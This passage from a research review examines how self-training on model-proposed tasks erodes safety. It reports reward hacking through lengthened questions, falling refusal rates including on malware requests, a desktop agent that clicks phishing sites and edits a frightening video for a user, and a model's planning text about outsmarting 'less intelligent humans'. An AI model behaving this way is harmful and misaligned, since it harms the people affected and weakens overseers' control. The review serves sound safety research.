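With 5% of the data, R-Few slightly outperformed General-Reasoner on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The ranking of R-Few and SPICE is less certain because *Learning What to Practice* lists lower scores for SPICE, 50.2 and 53.9, which come from another group's tests.

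R-Few's questions also kept a similar length and variety as they became harder. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of adjacent words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose, mainly because the questions had become much longer and so contained more word pairs. Yu and colleagues interpret the extra length as reward hacking, since it made questions harder without requiring deeper reasoning.

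It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from better questions, because the learner also trains directly on human answers. The published ablations do not separate the effect of this training from the effect of examples in the proposer's prompt.

Designers can steer training through their choice of examples. When Yu and colleagues used human data from only one subject, the model tended to improve most on tests of that subject, although maths data helped more widely. A designer who wants a model to practise physics can therefore supply physics examples without writing a formula for what makes a physics question worthwhile.

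## Safety tests of models before and after training on their own tasks

Training on its own tasks could make a model behave worse elsewhere, even if designers read every task and found nothing wrong. For example, a model that practises only on Python puzzles might become more willing to write malware. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for such changes by giving models the same safety tests before and after self-training. They call harmful side effects of self-improvement "misevolution".

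### Harmful requests to Absolute Zero models

The researchers tested four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained on self-written coding problems, along with the models they started from. They used four tests:

- HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, which the researchers put to the models directly, without any tricks to get round a refusal.
- HEx-PHI has 300 harmful instructions. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and anything below 5 counted as safe.
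- SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 questions covering many kinds of harm.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code. Only the coding models took this test.

The table gives the share of safe answers before and after self-training. For RedCode-Gen, it gives the share of requests that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
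| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop, on HEx-PHI, is eight answers out of 300 and could be due to chance. But SALAD-Bench has so many questions that luck in choosing them can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points.

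The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and only one afterwards. The test counts only clear refusals, so irrelevant or broken code scores no better than a working virus. The result therefore shows that the models refused less often, but not how much usable malware they produced.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers tended to fall over the run, so the damage seems to build up gradually instead of coming from one bad batch of tasks. They found only ordinary programming in the problems and solutions from the 7B coding model's self-play.

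### Planning and desktop agents

One of the two agents in the same study was trained with AgentGen, which has a language model invent environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on solutions to them. The agent started as the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. After training, it behaved safely in a smaller share of the 2,000 cases in Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated situations in which an agent could cause harm, than the original model did.

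SEAgent practises on desktop software with tasks from a model-written guidebook. It was tested on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that use computers. The next table shows how often it completed an unsafe action across all the cases and in some of the ten categories.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
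| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Social media | 0% | 0% |
| Recaptcha | 44.4% | 12.5% |

In one multimedia case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but after self-training it opened an image editor, added a caption and saved the result. Shao and colleagues also report that the original agent avoided clicking on phishing sites but lost this caution entirely after training.

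Greater skill probably explains part of the increase. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary software tasks had roughly tripled, to 34.5%, so it would complete more harmful tasks even if it were no more willing to attempt them. In the published phishing example from before training, the agent clicked on a chat box, waited, and then reported failure. It may have been cautious, or it may have been stuck. But skill is unlikely to explain all of the increase, because GPT-4o also judged the agent's intentions, and unsafe intentions became more common in most categories.

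The category figures are rough. The ten categories average about 14 cases each, and the phishing figures of 18.2% and 71.4% cannot both be shares of the same small number. The researchers must have counted different numbers of phishing cases before and after training.

### Anchoring the features behind refusals

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small chat models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, which they describe as reinforcement learning on maths problems the model generates. They then measured refusals on 520 harmful requests.

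Under both methods, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. With EVOL-RL, for example, Qwen3-4B went from 99.0% to 69.9%, Gemma-2-2B from 98.7% to 75.4%, and Llama-3.2-1B from 96.2% to 72.1%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. In a 5,000-step run, Gemma-2-2B's rate fell to 61.2%, so the decline slowed but did not stop.

Their remedy holds part of the network in place during training:

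1. A tool called a transcoder breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each of which is active on only some inputs.
2. The researchers run harmful prompts through the model and estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They multiply the feature's activation by how strongly a small change in it would affect the probability of refusing. They keep only features that matter across three different collections of prompts, which leaves 1.2% to 1.8% of the total.
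3. During self-training, they compare the activations of these features with their original values and penalise any change. The other features can change freely.

The training objective becomes

(self-training objective) − λ × (change in the refusal features)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as they did without it. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the penalty raised the final refusal rate from 69.9% to 98.5%, while the reasoning score was almost unchanged (64.6 compared with 64.7). Penalising unsafe answers with a separate reward model preserved fewer refusals and reduced the gains in reasoning.

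Liu and colleagues checked that the chosen features affect refusals. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas scaling randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. Since the model still refused almost half the requests, some refusals must depend on other features, which the penalty doesn't protect.

The remedy also has a drawback, which is that the models refused some harmless requests. The researchers report a rate below 18%, which could still be more than one in six. They give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and at 0.5 the Llama model refused only about 90% of harmful requests. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to search for a suitable value.

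### The missing control group

Refusals clearly fell after self-training, but this doesn't show that self-proposed tasks were the cause. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, whose work Shao and colleagues cite, had earlier found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues gives similar evidence. They collected the problems that the 7B coding model had solved correctly during self-play, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% before training to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They conclude that optimisation pressure may be a main cause. The result also shows that safety can decline without the loop of proposing and solving, since imitating a fixed set of harmless solutions reduced it more than self-play did. But the model had written those problems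 itself, so the experiment does not show whether human-written ones would have the same effect.

A plausible reason why they would is that Absolute Zero gives its heaviest penalty to answers in the wrong format, which would normally include refusals. None of the practice problems call for a refusal, so attempting the problem is always the better choice. The same would be true if the problems came from a textbook.

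Another weakness of the Absolute Zero scores is that all four models began as base models, which have learned to continue text but lack the later training that teaches chat models to refuse. Even before self-training, they gave unsafe answers to between 18% and 45% of the requests in the three general tests. Some of their "safe" answers may have been rambling text that happened to contain nothing harmful. If self-training made a model better at following instructions, its safety score could fall even if the model became no less cautious. This objection is weaker for AgentGen and the models in the circuit-anchor experiments, which started as chat models, and for SEAgent, which refused some harmful instructions at the start.

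A fair test would train two copies of one chat model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on problems it proposed itself and the other on problems people had chosen. If refusals fell by 25 points in the first copy and 24 in the second, the self-proposed tasks would explain almost none of the decline. If they fell by 25 and 5 points, those tasks would probably be the main cause. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a comparison copy on human-chosen problems, and studies that did are hard to find.

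The closest comparison is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the family of methods that includes Absolute Zero, maintains a model's safety guardrails. If this holds widely, it would strengthen the case against self-proposed tasks. But the comparison is not matched to the Absolute Zero models, and the prompt formats differed in both training and safety testing.

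Researchers could make a rough comparison without training any new models. Zhao and colleagues list several models that other groups trained from the same Qwen starting points on human-curated problems. These include versions of AceCoder, which were trained on 22,000 coding tasks. Running HarmBench on these models would at least show whether their refusals had fallen by a similar amount, although the training algorithms and lengths would differ.

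### SEABench: comparing each agent with a twin

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABENCH* that the misevolution study does not establish whether individual failures came from self-improvement or from chance or other causes. Their benchmark pairs each self-updating agent with a twin that cannot update itself. The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The self-updating agents improve by rewriting their instructions, memory or tools. One, for instance, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

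SEABench does not test training on self-proposed tasks, because the agents' weights stay fixed and users set the tasks. In the main results, the self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. The twins' perfect score results from how the tests were selected. Das and colleagues kept initial tests that the twin had passed, then rewrote them to find versions that the self-updating agent would fail and the twin would still pass.

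A less selective count includes every version of the tests that they tried along the way.

| | Twin failed | Twin passed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Self-updating agent passed | 242 | 2,088 |

The self-updating agents failed 1,105 times, but in more than half of those cases the twin failed too. In another 242 cases, only the twin failed, either by chance or because the updates had helped the self-updating agent. Overall, the self-updating agents failed 272 more times than their twins, a difference equal to about a quarter of their failures. That difference is too large to be chance, but attributing every failure to self-improvement would overstate its effect about fourfold. These figures may not reflect ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

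Before-and-after scores don't show how many individual answers changed. On HarmBench, the 7B coding model gave 282 safe answers before self-play and 254 afterwards. This drop could mean that 28 answers became unsafe and the rest stayed the same, or that 60 became unsafe and 32 became safe. Publishing the results for each request would make it easier to distinguish a consistent loss of caution from random changes.

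Comparing a model with its untrained twin also can't show which part of the training caused the harm. Das and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. To attribute an effect to a particular update, they would need a twin that differed only in that update. For self-proposed tasks, the equivalent twin is the copy trained on human-chosen problems.

### Forgetting, new aims and the "uh-oh moment"

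Every case in HarmBench and the other request-based tests contains a harmful request from a user. A model that starts complying with these requests may only have lost the habit of refusing, and that loss is all the tests can detect. They can't detect a new unwanted aim that the model would pursue even when nobody asked.

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that models forget their safety training. Liu and colleagues preserved refusals by holding a small set of features steady, with almost no effect on what the models learned. Shao and colleagues trained the self-trained 7B base model further on 1,000 examples of safer answers, which raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the 64.0% it had scored before self-training. The losses may extend beyond refusals. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), agents based on Qwen3-8B became easier to jailbreak and scored lower on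 truthfulness as self-training went on.

Shao and colleagues suggest that SEAgent both forgot its safety rules and learned "an obsession with task execution itself". Its training could plausibly cause such an obsession, since it rewards the agent for completing tasks that are meant to be feasible. But an agent that had only forgotten how to refuse would also have edited the frightening video. Harmless tasks would be a better test for the obsession. Researchers could tell the agent to stop halfway, or block access to a file it needs, and see whether the trained agent carries on more often than the original.

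The Absolute Zero paper reports a more dramatic hint of a new aim, which Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote, while planning a new problem for itself, that it should design a ludicrously convoluted Python function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Much of this passage echoes the task the proposer was given. Its prompt asks for a puzzle that is hard for a "test subject" and describes it as an IQ test, and the reward is highest for problems that the learner usually fails, so the proposer's job is, in a sense, to outsmart the learner. The remark about less intelligent humans does not come from the prompt, but the passage is partly nonsense. It mentions a machine learning model called "Snippi", and elsewhere the same Llama model wrote that a variable has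 the value "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program.

A single example shows that the model can produce such text, but not how common the text is, whether the model would have written it before self-training, or whether it affected anything the model did. Zhao and colleagues say that concerning passages appeared occasionally and recommend more work on safety during training. A more informative study would sample thousands of plans from the same prompts at step 0 and step 132, count the hostile ones, and check whether the programs that followed them were any different.
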